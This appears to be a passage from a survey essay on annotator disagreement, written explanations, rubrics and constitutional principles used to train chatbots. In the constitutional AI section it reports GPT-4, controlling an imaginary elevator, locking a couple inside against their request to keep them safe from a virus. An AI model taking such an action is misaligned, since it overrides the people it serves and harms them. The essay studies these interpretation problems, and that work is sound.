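For the study of meaning in life, Pew's researchers drew up 20 categories and revised the definitions until they could apply them consistently. They coded 150 answers, agreed on a single correct coding for each, and tested nine new coders against those codings. A coder needed a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.7 to begin work, and those who scored lower practiced on more answers until they improved. Overall, the nine reached 0.77 on answers in English, with partial credit for overlapping sets of categories. Professional translators coded the answers in other languages and reached 0.70 in a test against the researchers.

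These scores measure how well the coders learned one set of rules, as under the prescriptive paradigm. The respondents might have sorted their own answers differently.

Some categories were easier to apply than others. Pew Research Center's *Methodology for comparing 2017 and 2021 U.S. surveys* (2021) reports an alpha of 1.0 for pets and 0.99 for family and children in Americans' 2017 answers, but 0.76 for difficulties or challenges. Coders can easily see whether someone mentioned a cat, but they may disagree about whether "my job keeps me busy" describes a difficulty. Annotators' reasons for a judgment are likely to be like the job example more often than the cat example.

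Topics that coders find difficult may also drop out of the results. In Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Find Meaning in Life*, an earlier analysis of the same answers, researchers set aside more than a dozen topics because the coders agreed too little, but later recovered most of them by rewriting the definitions. The coders also resolved their disagreements to produce a "ground truth" for each category, so the open answers still ended up with a gold label. For almost all topics, the researchers then searched for keywords, a method that could count "working out" as a reference to a job.

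Language models can code the answers faster, but they may hide that an answer is open to interpretation. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys. Two researchers had already sorted the answers into 22 categories, with a kappa of 0.91, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements.

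GPT-4o, the best of the three models, had an average F1 of about 0.7 across the categories, measured against the human codes. After further training on 4,048 of the answers, it reached 0.87 on the rest. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate. But accuracy against a settled human code does not show whether a model can identify answers that people would interpret differently from one another.

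Running a model twice does not show this either. GPT-4o's two sets of codes had an agreement score of 0.99 out of 1, even though it often differed from the human coders. A model that gives the same code twice does not alert a researcher to an ambiguous answer, as disagreement between two human coders can.

Without further training, the models also put far too few answers in the catch-all category for unclear and unlisted reasons, which changed how common different reasons appeared. This is a particular problem for free text, because unexpected answers belong in that category until someone creates a better one. Training GPT-4o on the human codes largely fixed the problem, but required thousands of answers that people had already sorted.

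### Combining open answers and lists

A wiki survey lets participants add options to the list as they answer. Salganik developed the method with Karen Levy and used it with the New York City Mayor's Office to collect ideas for a greener city. The office began with 25 ideas. Participants saw two at a time and chose the better one or said they couldn't decide. They could judge as many pairs as they liked and submit their own ideas, which the office reviewed before adding them to the pool.

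Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. A fixed list of the original 25 ideas would have left out those eight, and an ordinary open question would not have shown what other people thought of them.

Annotation projects could use the same approach to collect reasons. One annotator might write that a chatbot's reply could make a lonely person feel rejected, and others could then say whether they agree. Their answers would separate people who reject the reason from people who hadn't thought of it. But whoever approves new entries can still exclude an unpopular view. The project would need to keep each person's choices as well as the ranking of the entries.

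The random probe, which Schuman proposed in 1966, is a cheaper way to combine open and closed questions. Everyone answers the closed question, and a randomly chosen group then explains their answers in their own words. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, argue that researchers should use such questions more often, since they show how people understood the options and can reveal answers that the list omitted. Because the group is random, researchers can estimate how common each explanation is among all respondents, but they won't know why any particular person outside the group answered as they did.

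When the same people answer both open and closed questions, the order matters. Pew Research Center warns that people are much more likely to mention an idea in an open answer if it appeared in an earlier closed question. If annotators write first, they can report reasons the researchers had not foreseen, and a list afterward can show whether they also hold views they did not mention. Differences in those unforeseen reasons are lost if annotators only get a list. Researchers who use only a text box miss differences in the unmentioned views, and may also merge some stated differences when they code the answers.

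## What written explanations reveal about disagreement

The best evidence that text uncovers disagreement comes from datasets in which annotators choose a label and also explain it, so that researchers can compare the two. Many of these datasets concern natural language inference. In this task, an annotator reads a passage called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

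*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses an item in which a speaker complains that a place is "not large enough", although about 40,000 people once squeezed into it. For the hypothesis "It doesn't hold many people", three annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The place is probably a stadium, and the premise doesn't make clear whether 40,000 is many for one. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted 510 items by the likely source of disagreement, such as a vague word or guidelines that don't specify whether both sentences describe the same event. They had to infer these sources from the sentences and the votes, because nobody had asked the annotators for their reasons.

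### Different reasons for the same label

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset for which 48 native English speakers labeled 122 items and explained every label they chose. At least ten people judged each item. Annotators were told to refer to specific parts of the sentences and to add something new instead of repeating the text.

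In one premise, a speaker gets sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose contradiction because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. A third chose neutral because the speaker could complain about summer's heat too. Learning that the speaker also hates hot weather would undermine the second annotator's reason but not the first's. The soft label is 65 percent contradiction and 35 percent neutral, which groups both reasons for contradiction under one number.

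Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation and found it in 16 of the 122 items, or about 13 percent. They counted two explanations as different if the annotators focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The researchers chose 110 of the items because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so the share may differ in ordinary data.

The explanations also changed the researchers' account of why labels differed. On 28 items, annotators were answering different questions. For example, one hypothesis states that the commentator George Stephanopoulos has a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether the following was large, and others judged whether his stance was the reason for it. When one of the researchers used the explanations to reclassify the items, the result agreed poorly with the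 earlier classification (alpha = 0.30). Even linguists could not reliably work out annotators' reasons from the sentences and votes, though changes to the categories may explain some of the gap. The explanations also showed that six responses, spread over three items, came from people who had misread the sentences.

*LITEX* (2025) measures within-label variation on a larger scale by sorting explanations into eight kinds of reasoning. Six rely on the text: what a word refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, missing information and logical conflict. Of the other two, one relies on everyday facts and the other on knowledge of social norms and typical causes. A trained annotator classified explanations for 1,002 items from e-SNLI, which has three explanations for each item's single label. On 61.2 percent of the items, the explanations used more than one kind of reasoning.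 A second person classified a separate sample and largely agreed with the first (kappa 0.86).

The researchers split up explanations that contained several reasons, which produced 102 extra pieces of text. Even if 102 items had a second kind of reasoning only because of these extra pieces, about 51 percent of the items would still have had more than one kind without them. This is far above LiveNLI's 13 percent, partly because two explanations can fall into different categories without being very different. The writers also had to explain labels that other people had chosen, so the figure reflects how many ways people can defend a label, not how often they choose it for different reasons.

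Highlighting words is a cheaper way to collect reasons, but it misses some of these differences. For example, two people highlighted the same words in one item, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

### Similar reasons for different labels

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* applies the same eight categories to datasets in which annotators explained their own labels. For each item, the researchers compared four annotators' explanations and counted how many of the six possible pairs used the same kind of reasoning. The table gives the average share of matching pairs.

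| How the four labels split | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three to one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two to two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Two, one and one | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, about a quarter of annotator pairs in VariErr and more than a third in LiveNLI reasoned differently. In LiveNLI, annotators who agreed on the label were only slightly more likely to reason in the same way than those who disagreed. The link was stronger in the other direction, since two annotators who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label.

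One item shows both patterns. The premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis calls the hunches unrealistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text gives no information about how plausible the hunches were. Another chose contradiction and wrote, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." Both pointed to the same missing information, so they may have disagreed only about what counts as a contradiction, which would be a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense. Two others also chose contradiction, but they argued that the hunches were probably realistic. One reasoned that an author planning to write about a topic likely knows something about it. A table of labels would group these two with the annotator who chose contradiction only because the information was missing.

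### More evidence, different reasons

Explanations can also show that a person's reasoning has changed when the label has not. *In the Eye of the Beholder* had five annotators judge each of 225 hypotheses twice, first against a photograph's caption and then against the photograph itself. With the photograph, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, even though a photograph contains details that a caption leaves out. The average entropy of the labels barely changed. The annotators were also fairly sure of their conflicting answers. With captions, their average confidence was 4.67 out of 6 when they split three to two, compared with 5.39 when they were unanimous.

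The researchers then compared each annotator's two explanations on the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Both the label and the reason changed in 414 of the 850 pairs and stayed the same in 234. In another 157, the annotator kept the label but gave a new reason. Among annotators who kept their label and explained themselves clearly, about 40 percent changed their reason. Nobody judged the same caption twice, so some people might have given a new reason even without the photograph.

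### Separating mistakes from defensible differences

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to find out which disagreements were mistakes. Four annotators explained each label they chose in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs for 500 items. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the pairs, including their own, without names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it.

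In one item, the premise is that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis is that they helped convert people. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that the speaker "does not understand". That explanation has nothing to do with the item, and all four rejected it in the second round, including the annotator who wrote it.

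Another item is less clear-cut. The premise gives the price of a newspaper preprint as "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, but later rejected this explanation, probably after noticing that the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label is an error under the paper's rule, but a vote among the other annotators would have kept it.

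| Labels counted | Label-explanation pairs | Different labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those whose author still accepted the explanation | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those accepted by at least two of the other three | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

When annotators reviewed their own labels, they removed 129 of 878 distinct labels, or about 15 percent. An average of 1.5 labels per item remained, so most of the variation was not error that the annotators could recognize. Removing labels that other people reject almost guarantees higher agreement, so the rise in agreement is less informative than it looks, especially in the last row.

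Some of the "errors" may be changes of mind. The annotators read one another's reasons before judging their own, so someone who had sincerely chosen contradiction could have switched after reading a good argument for neutral. In that case, the annotators really did disagree at first, and reading the explanations resolved it. Comparing this procedure with a second round in which people saw only their own explanations would help separate persuasion from error.

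Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether other methods could find the errors. They ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious and scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100 percent when every error comes first and was 14.7 percent for a random order. Ranking labels by how often the other annotators had accepted their explanations scored 46.5 percent, compared with 40.8 percent for counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label. Combining those counts with how easily a small model learned each label scored 50.4 percent without using the explanations. Explanations were therefore necessary for the answer key, which depended on people reviewing their own reasons, but not for guessing which labels were wrong.

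### Estimating a hundred votes from four explanations

If explanations show which readings are possible, a few might be enough to predict how a large group would vote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, tested this on 341 VariErr items that 100 crowd workers had also labeled for another dataset, ChaosNLI. They put each item's four VariErr explanations into a language model's prompt, asked it to choose a label, and used its probabilities for the three labels to estimate the vote. They averaged over different orders of the labels because models tend to favor the first one.

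On average, about 30 percent of the votes would have had to move for the four annotators' own label shares to match the 100-person vote (a total variation distance of 0.296). Total variation distance, one of three distance measures reported, is half the Manhattan distance between two distributions.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) then asked in *A Rose by Any Other Name* whether people needed to write the explanations. They had a language model list possible explanations for each label, then selected ones to match the labels the annotators had chosen. The table gives the distance from the 100-person vote.

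| What the model saw besides the item | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| One model-written explanation for each of the three labels | 0.310 | 0.275 |
| Human labels and human explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Human labels and model-written explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |

Labeled explanations improved GPT-4o's estimates of the 100-person vote considerably and Llama 3's slightly. Even without them, both models' estimates were a little closer to that vote than the four annotators' label shares were, partly because four votes give only a rough estimate. The best estimates still misplaced more than a fifth of the votes.

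Model-written explanations worked about as well as human ones, provided that human labels guided their selection. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant explanations that supported the same labels, the estimates became clearly worse, although irrelevant text may mislead a model more than no text would. The improvement apparently came from relevant arguments for the labels that people had chosen, whoever wrote them. This supports using explanations to predict votes, but it does not show that the annotators' explanations reported their actual thinking, since a model that knew nothing about that thinking could write explanations that were about as useful.

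### Describing an annotator in words

An explanation usually concerns one item, but text can also describe how a person judges many items. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a description of the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, predicted the person's other ratings from the profile.

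To measure how much the profile preserved, they trained versions of the decoder with different information about each person and tested them on people who had not been in the training data. Let $L_0$ be the decoder's average prediction loss with no information about the person, $L_E$ its loss with the person's example ratings, and $L_V$ its loss with a profile written from the same examples. The share of usable information that the profile kept is

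$$\frac{L_0 - L_V}{L_0 - L_E}$$

For example, if the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.70 with the examples and to 0.76 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.14/0.20, or 70 percent, of the improvement. The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70 percent on each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgments. They were more informative than demographic details, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive.

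A few descriptions could capture many of the differences between annotators. On the chatbot safety data, assigning each annotator to one of two profiles kept 60 percent of the usable information. Grouping worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments.

Text can therefore carry much of what distinguishes one annotator from another, in a form that people can read and question. But "usable" information here means information that this decoder could use, and the quality of the profiles depended on the model that wrote them. Profiles from two smaller models gave no significant improvement on the chatbot safety data. The profiles were also based on people's choices rather than their own accounts of their values, so the people described might not recognize themselves. The raw examples still predicted people's ratings better than the profiles did.

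### Do people know their own reasons?

A common objection is that people make a choice first and compose a reason afterward. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, and they picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings as a reason. They described nonexistent differences between the pairs instead.

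Wu (2026) recounts that experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* and reports a similar result from 50 people who compared chatbot answers. Four times per person, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". People took about as long to justify the swapped answers as their real choices, and wrote about as much.

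*From Ground Truth to Measurement* treats this as less of a problem for VariErr, describing its explanations as reasoning recorded during labeling, not later rationalization. Writing at the time prevents some forgetting and ensures that the explanation comes from the person who chose the label, but the participants in Wu's experiment also wrote immediately. VariErr's annotators still accepted 89 percent of their own explanations after a month. This is weak evidence that the explanations gave their actual reasons, because people can find a reason convincing without having acted on it. Majorities of the other annotators accepted 83 percent of the same explanations.

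Wu's test was demanding because participants could no longer see both answers and had little stake in unfamiliar text. Some participants did not report the swap but wrote justifications that matched the answer they had originally chosen. Their original preference was therefore still present in the text, although the recorded choice was the opposite.

How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher deciding whether contradiction is a defensible label for "I'm so sick of summer" needs a good argument for it, whether or not that argument was the annotator's actual reason. But stated reasons can mislead a researcher who wants to predict the annotator's next choice. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, but urgency did not predict which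 emails they chose. The researchers suggest that people preferred to give a respectable reason rather than admit they wanted to avoid effort, or that urgent emails were easier to remember.

### Missing and misleading explanations

Even an honest explanation can omit the real cause. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) points out that most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. People may likewise recognize that one sentence follows from another without being able to say how. In e-SNLI, someone explained why "Men are attending a festival" follows from a description of men at a gay pride festival by writing, "The men are attending the festival." People can also be unaware of their biases. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

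Better questions can reduce the number of empty explanations. Tan compares two studies in which annotators judged whether a text was positive or negative. In one, they had to give the most important words for persuading someone to see a film. In the other, they had to give every word that expressed the sentiment. Annotators with the same opinion would respond to these instructions differently. Precise instructions, such as LiveNLI's request for new information, make explanations easier to compare, but people still can't report causes they are unaware of. To find such causes, researchers have to vary the possible ones, such as the position of the stockings, and see whether the choices change.

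Explanations also reflect how well people write, and Chen and colleagues found that annotators have recognizable styles. A well-written explanation may not support its label. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3 explain labels for 35 items, only about 60 percent of its explanations were both plausible and relevant to the label. One explanation for a contradiction label was that the hypothesis "may or may not have been true", which is a reason to choose neutral. Newer models would probably do better, but people make the same kind of mistake. Other annotators can catch some of these cases by judging whether a reason fits its label, as in VariErr, although they may also favor good writing.

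### The cost of asking for reasons

VariErr's annotators each spent about 26 hours on labels and explanations for 500 items, or roughly three minutes per item, and another 15 hours on the second round. At the first round's pace, collecting explanations from 100 people would take more than five hours of work per item.

Asking people to highlight words costs less than asking them to write explanations. *ER-Test* (2022) reports that annotators in a timing experiment received 25 cents per item for a label, 30 cents for highlighted words and 35 cents for both, based on rough estimates of the time required. But highlights would not have separated the two arguments about the tank top.

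Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compared 101 papers on subjective annotation with the methods of qualitative research. They recommend asking annotators to explain their labels and rewarding thoughtful answers, but accept that explanations may be unnecessary when a project needs only basic labels. A project can also save money by asking only some of the annotators for reasons (a random probe), though a small group may miss rare reasons.

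### Without the label

Written explanations do not make labels unnecessary. In the item about the author's hunches, two annotators mentioned missing information, but one chose neutral and the other chose contradiction. Someone who read only the explanations would probably group these annotators together and would not know that their labels differed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues measured this loss by giving language models the same four explanations with and without a closing phrase that stated the label. In early trials, models had sometimes taken phrases such as "do not mention" as support for contradiction, when annotators had used them to support neutral. The researchers also trained a small model on each set of estimates and tested its labels on other items. In the table, lower distances and higher F1 scores are better.

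| What the model saw | Llama 3: distance | Llama 3: F1 | Mixtral: distance | Mixtral: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item only | 0.284 | 0.528 | 0.340 | 0.466 |
| Four explanations | 0.281 | 0.601 | 0.295 | 0.502 |
| Four explanations with their labels | 0.266 | 0.598 | 0.239 | 0.565 |

Without the labels, Mixtral lost more than half of the improvement in distance, and Llama 3 lost most of its much smaller improvement. But Llama 3's estimates were as useful for training the small model without the labels as with them. Better models may recover more of the missing labels from the text, but they cannot recover a choice that the text leaves unclear, which the annotator could have recorded with one click.

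## Principles, rubrics and group statements that people read differently

An annotator's explanation usually concerns one item, while a principle applies to many, most of which its supporters have never seen. People can therefore agree on a principle while expecting different results from it.

Suppose ten annotators approve the principle "The chatbot must not harm users" and then apply it to a reply that could hurt a lonely person's feelings. Six count hurt feelings as harm and say the reply breaks the principle. Four were thinking of physical danger and say it doesn't. The vote on the principle has an entropy of 0 bits, while the vote on the reply has 0.97. A project that keeps only the principle has no record of the split, much as Kent's board had none when it agreed on "a serious possibility".

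### In defense of vague agreement

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defends agreements that leave part of a question open. People can agree on a result for different reasons. For example, two people may want to protect an endangered species, one for its own sake and the other because it may be useful to humans. People can also agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as supporters of racial equality do about affirmative action. Agreement on a result resembles within-label variation. Agreement on a principle alone is riskier for annotation, because people still disagree when they apply it.

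Sunstein was mainly defending agreement on results. Judges with different moral theories still have to decide cases together, and they have little time for philosophy. A court that rules on narrow grounds doesn't tell the losing side that its deepest convictions are wrong. Leaving the theory open also makes it easier for people to change their minds later. He accepted that such agreements can be unjust and that some problems need a fuller theory.

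Legislators rely on open wording too. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that ambiguity can help a statute pass, because each drafter can support it under their preferred meaning. Broad wording also leaves room for unforeseen circumstances. The disagreement returns when someone has to apply the statute, but by then agencies can write detailed regulations, courts can follow earlier rulings, and legislatures can amend the text. Drafting records also help judges work out the purpose of the wording. Vague principles for AI systems are harder to defend because, as He, Nadeem and colleagues point out, AI training has few comparable safeguards.

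### Training on written principles

Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, trains a chatbot on a list of principles called a constitution. The chatbot first answers harmful requests. A copy of the chatbot criticizes each answer using a randomly chosen principle, and the chatbot revises the answer. After several rounds, developers train a new model on the revised answers. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judging model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle. Developers use these choices for further training.

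The people who wrote the principles take no part in these decisions. If a principle says to minimize harm, the judging model might count only physical harm in one case and include reputational damage in the next. To show how far an interpretation can go, He and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 learned that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and when a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the elevator to keep them safe.

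Anthropic's developers chose the original principles themselves. For a later project, Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to submit statements and vote on one another's through Polis, an online platform. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organizers identified groups of people with similar opinions and kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the groups. They then rewrote these statements as instructions for choosing between two answers.

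Votes on statements can expose disagreement. One participant proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The votes show how much support each idea had, until the organizers filter out the conflict. But they don't show whether a statement's supporters understood it the same way. He et al. object that principles such as choosing the "most acceptable" answer give no clear guidance. A search for statements that every group accepts may favor vague wording, because a more precise statement gives some group a reason to vote against it.

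### How models read the same rule

He and colleagues used language models to measure how much interpretations of a principle can differ. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude into rules, and five models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent.

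He and colleagues measured the disagreement as the entropy of the five models' verdicts, which is 0.72 bits for a 4–1 split and 0.97 bits for a 3–2 split. They then used 5,000 conversations to test two ways of reducing it.

One was to prescribe a method of interpretation. He and colleagues adapted 12 methods from legal practice, including a narrow reading that keeps to the literal text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose, and told all five models to use the same method. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no prescribed method. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

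He and colleagues also argue that shortening the list of permitted methods can only lower the entropy, but it can sometimes raise it. If nine of the 12 methods lead to one verdict and three to the other, the entropy is 0.81 bits. Removing six of the nine leaves three methods for each verdict and raises the entropy to 1 bit.

The other approach was to rewrite the rules. A single model judged each conversation 12 times, using a different method each time, to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and He and colleagues looked for those with the lowest average entropy. In one version, the smaller model also earned a reward for changing few characters. Seven people then judged whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. The table shows the best revisions in which most of the seven saw no substantial change.

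| Original rule: the response must ... | Rewritten rule: the response must ... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain content that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
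| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

When one of 12 interpreters dissents, the entropy is 0.41 bits. The original rule about overall threats therefore produced about as much disagreement as one dissenter on every conversation would. The rewritten rule's 0.033 bits would correspond to one dissenter in about 8 percent of conversations.

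### Settling a dispute or picking a side

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cake recipe. The recipe does nothing to "discourage and oppose" torture, so a literal reader could say that it breaks the original rule, while another reader would say that the rule doesn't apply. Under the new wording, both can accept the recipe because it clearly doesn't promote torture. Much of the improvement may come from cases like this, since few ordinary conversations involve torture.

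If all the supporters of the original rule only wanted to stop the chatbot from promoting cruelty, the new wording matches what they already meant. They disagreed about the recipe only because of how the rule was worded, and the rewrite settles the dispute. But some supporters may have wanted the chatbot to object when a user praises cruelty. The new wording leaves out what they wanted, because a chatbot that changes the subject hasn't promoted anything. The entropy can fall just as far in both cases, and it would fall to zero for a useless rule that every possible response satisfied.

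He et al. acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. Limiting the number of changed characters is weak protection, since adding "not" can reverse a rule. Asking people whether the meaning has changed is better, but they may not think of the cases where the difference matters. A stronger test would be to ask supporters of the original rule to judge conversations where the two versions lead to different verdicts.

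Even if everyone agrees under a fixed method of interpretation, the outcome can depend on which method the developers chose. On some conversations, the narrow and broad methods led the same model to opposite verdicts. Leaving the method open isn't neutral either, because without instructions all five models leaned toward broad readings overall, although most read a rule about being ethical and avoiding racism more narrowly. If developers name the method, outsiders can at least object to it.

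These results come from models, and people might disagree about different rules than the models did. The 12 interpreters in the rewriting experiment were all the same model with different instructions, so a wording that satisfied them all might still divide readers with different values.

### Rubrics and what their authors remember

A rubric replaces a broad principle with a list of criteria, which should leave less room for interpretation. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, wrote rubrics with ten blind or low-vision people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In workshops, participants discussed which pictures of objects from their culture the public should see, and why. The researchers turned the participants' comments into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a guide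 cane has white sections. An image passes only if it meets every criterion.

The participants had disagreed about whole images as well as details, with verdicts differing on 33 percent of the images across the workshops. Johnson and colleagues left highly contested criteria out of the rubrics. For example, participants disagreed about whether red reflective tape on a guide cane was appropriate, perhaps because red tape often signals that the user is deafblind. The rubric doesn't mention tape. The omission hides the disagreement and partly decides it, because a cane with red tape can pass. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks repeating dominant views.

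They then tested how consistently two people could apply the finished rubrics to 50 new images of each object. One had run the workshops and written the rubric. The other was a member of the research team who had not worked with the participants. The last column of the table shows what the agreement would have been if the second person had rejected every image.

| Object | Images the rubric's author passed | Agreement | Agreement if the second person rejected everything |
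|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The high agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because most images failed. Agreement on the racing boat was perfect because both people rejected all 50 images. For the braille notetaker, someone who rejected every image without reading the rubric would have matched its author more often than the second person did. The guide cane is the most informative case because it had the most even mix of passes and failures, and the two people agreed on only 64 percent of its images.

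Some disagreements came from careless wording. The second person took "sections that are a white color" to mean that a cane needed at least two white sections, while the author meant that one was enough. Changing a few words would fix this.

Other disagreements were harder to fix. Under one criterion, a Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishment", and the two people agreed on only 58 percent of the images. The author remembered that workshop participants had accepted a decorated border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second person, who had not been there, allowed no embellishment at all. The rubric left out the distinction that the participants cared about. A good record of the workshops would have preserved it. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving annotators example images and guidance on borderline cases.

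### Adding up the criteria

Training raters together does not necessarily solve the problem. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 631 German students' answers to four economics tasks and four medical ones. Two to five people rated each answer, after they had received training, tried out the criteria and discussed their results.

The raters often disagreed anyway. Only three of the 27 economics criteria reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667, and all three were about whether the student had made a serious attempt at the task. In medicine, where many criteria were about whether the answer mentioned a particular diagnosis or symptom, 29 of 68 reached that level. The table shows the results for an economics task about personalized "nudges" to save energy. The overall score is the average of the six criteria, rescaled to 0–1.

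| What the raters judged | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer reaches a clear conclusion | 0.04 |
| Whether it contains coherent economic argument | 0.17 |
| How coherent it is, from 0 to 3 | 0.30 |
| How many arguments it gives, up to 4 | 0.31 |
| Whether it has arguments for and against | 0.40 |
| Whether it refers to the problem | 0.65 |
| Overall score | 0.65 |

Raters can give the same overall score while disagreeing on individual criteria. For example, one may give a student credit for the conclusion but not for arguing both sides, while another does the reverse. Averaging also cancels out some random errors. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that the overall score is more suitable for judging a student's general level. But a student who wants to know whether the conclusion was clear would get an answer that depends on the rater. Developers who use summed rubric scores as training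 rewards lose the same information about individual criteria.

Some of the disagreement was systematic. In the energy task, one rater judged conclusions very differently from the others, which suggests a different idea of what counts as a conclusion. The overall score hides this difference, but the separate scores show who disagreed and on which criterion. Finding out why would require asking the raters.

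A low alpha can also exaggerate disagreement. For 93 percent of answers in a task about pilots' pay, the raters were unanimous about whether the student had made a serious attempt, yet alpha was only 0.15. They nearly always said yes, so a few differences had a large effect on alpha. Adding up the criteria doesn't always improve agreement either. In a medical task about breathing problems, seven of the 16 individual criteria had a higher alpha than the overall score.

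### From many opinions to ten principles

Rubric authors can discuss a few dozen people's comments one by one, but developers need a program to merge thousands. *Grounded Constitutional AI*, the method that *Beyond Preferences* introduced, uses two kinds of free text: annotators' reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and general descriptions of how AI should behave that people wrote before using the chatbots in the study.

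Annotators' reasons can explain a preference in ways that a label can't. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite replies. A program given only that choice might infer that people like detail, when the annotator had objected to the shorter reply's tone, which seemed snarky and dismissive. But several later steps can discard this information.

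| Step | What the program does | How a minority view can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | A language model turns each comment into one or more general principles | The model omits a point or a condition |
| Embed | Another model represents each principle as a list of numbers | Opposite views on one topic get similar numbers |
| Cluster | The program groups principles with similar numbers | A rare view joins a larger group |
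| Summarize | A language model condenses the five principles nearest the center of each group | Views at the edge of the group have no influence |
| Select | The program scores the summaries and keeps the highest-scoring ones | A rare view gets a low score |

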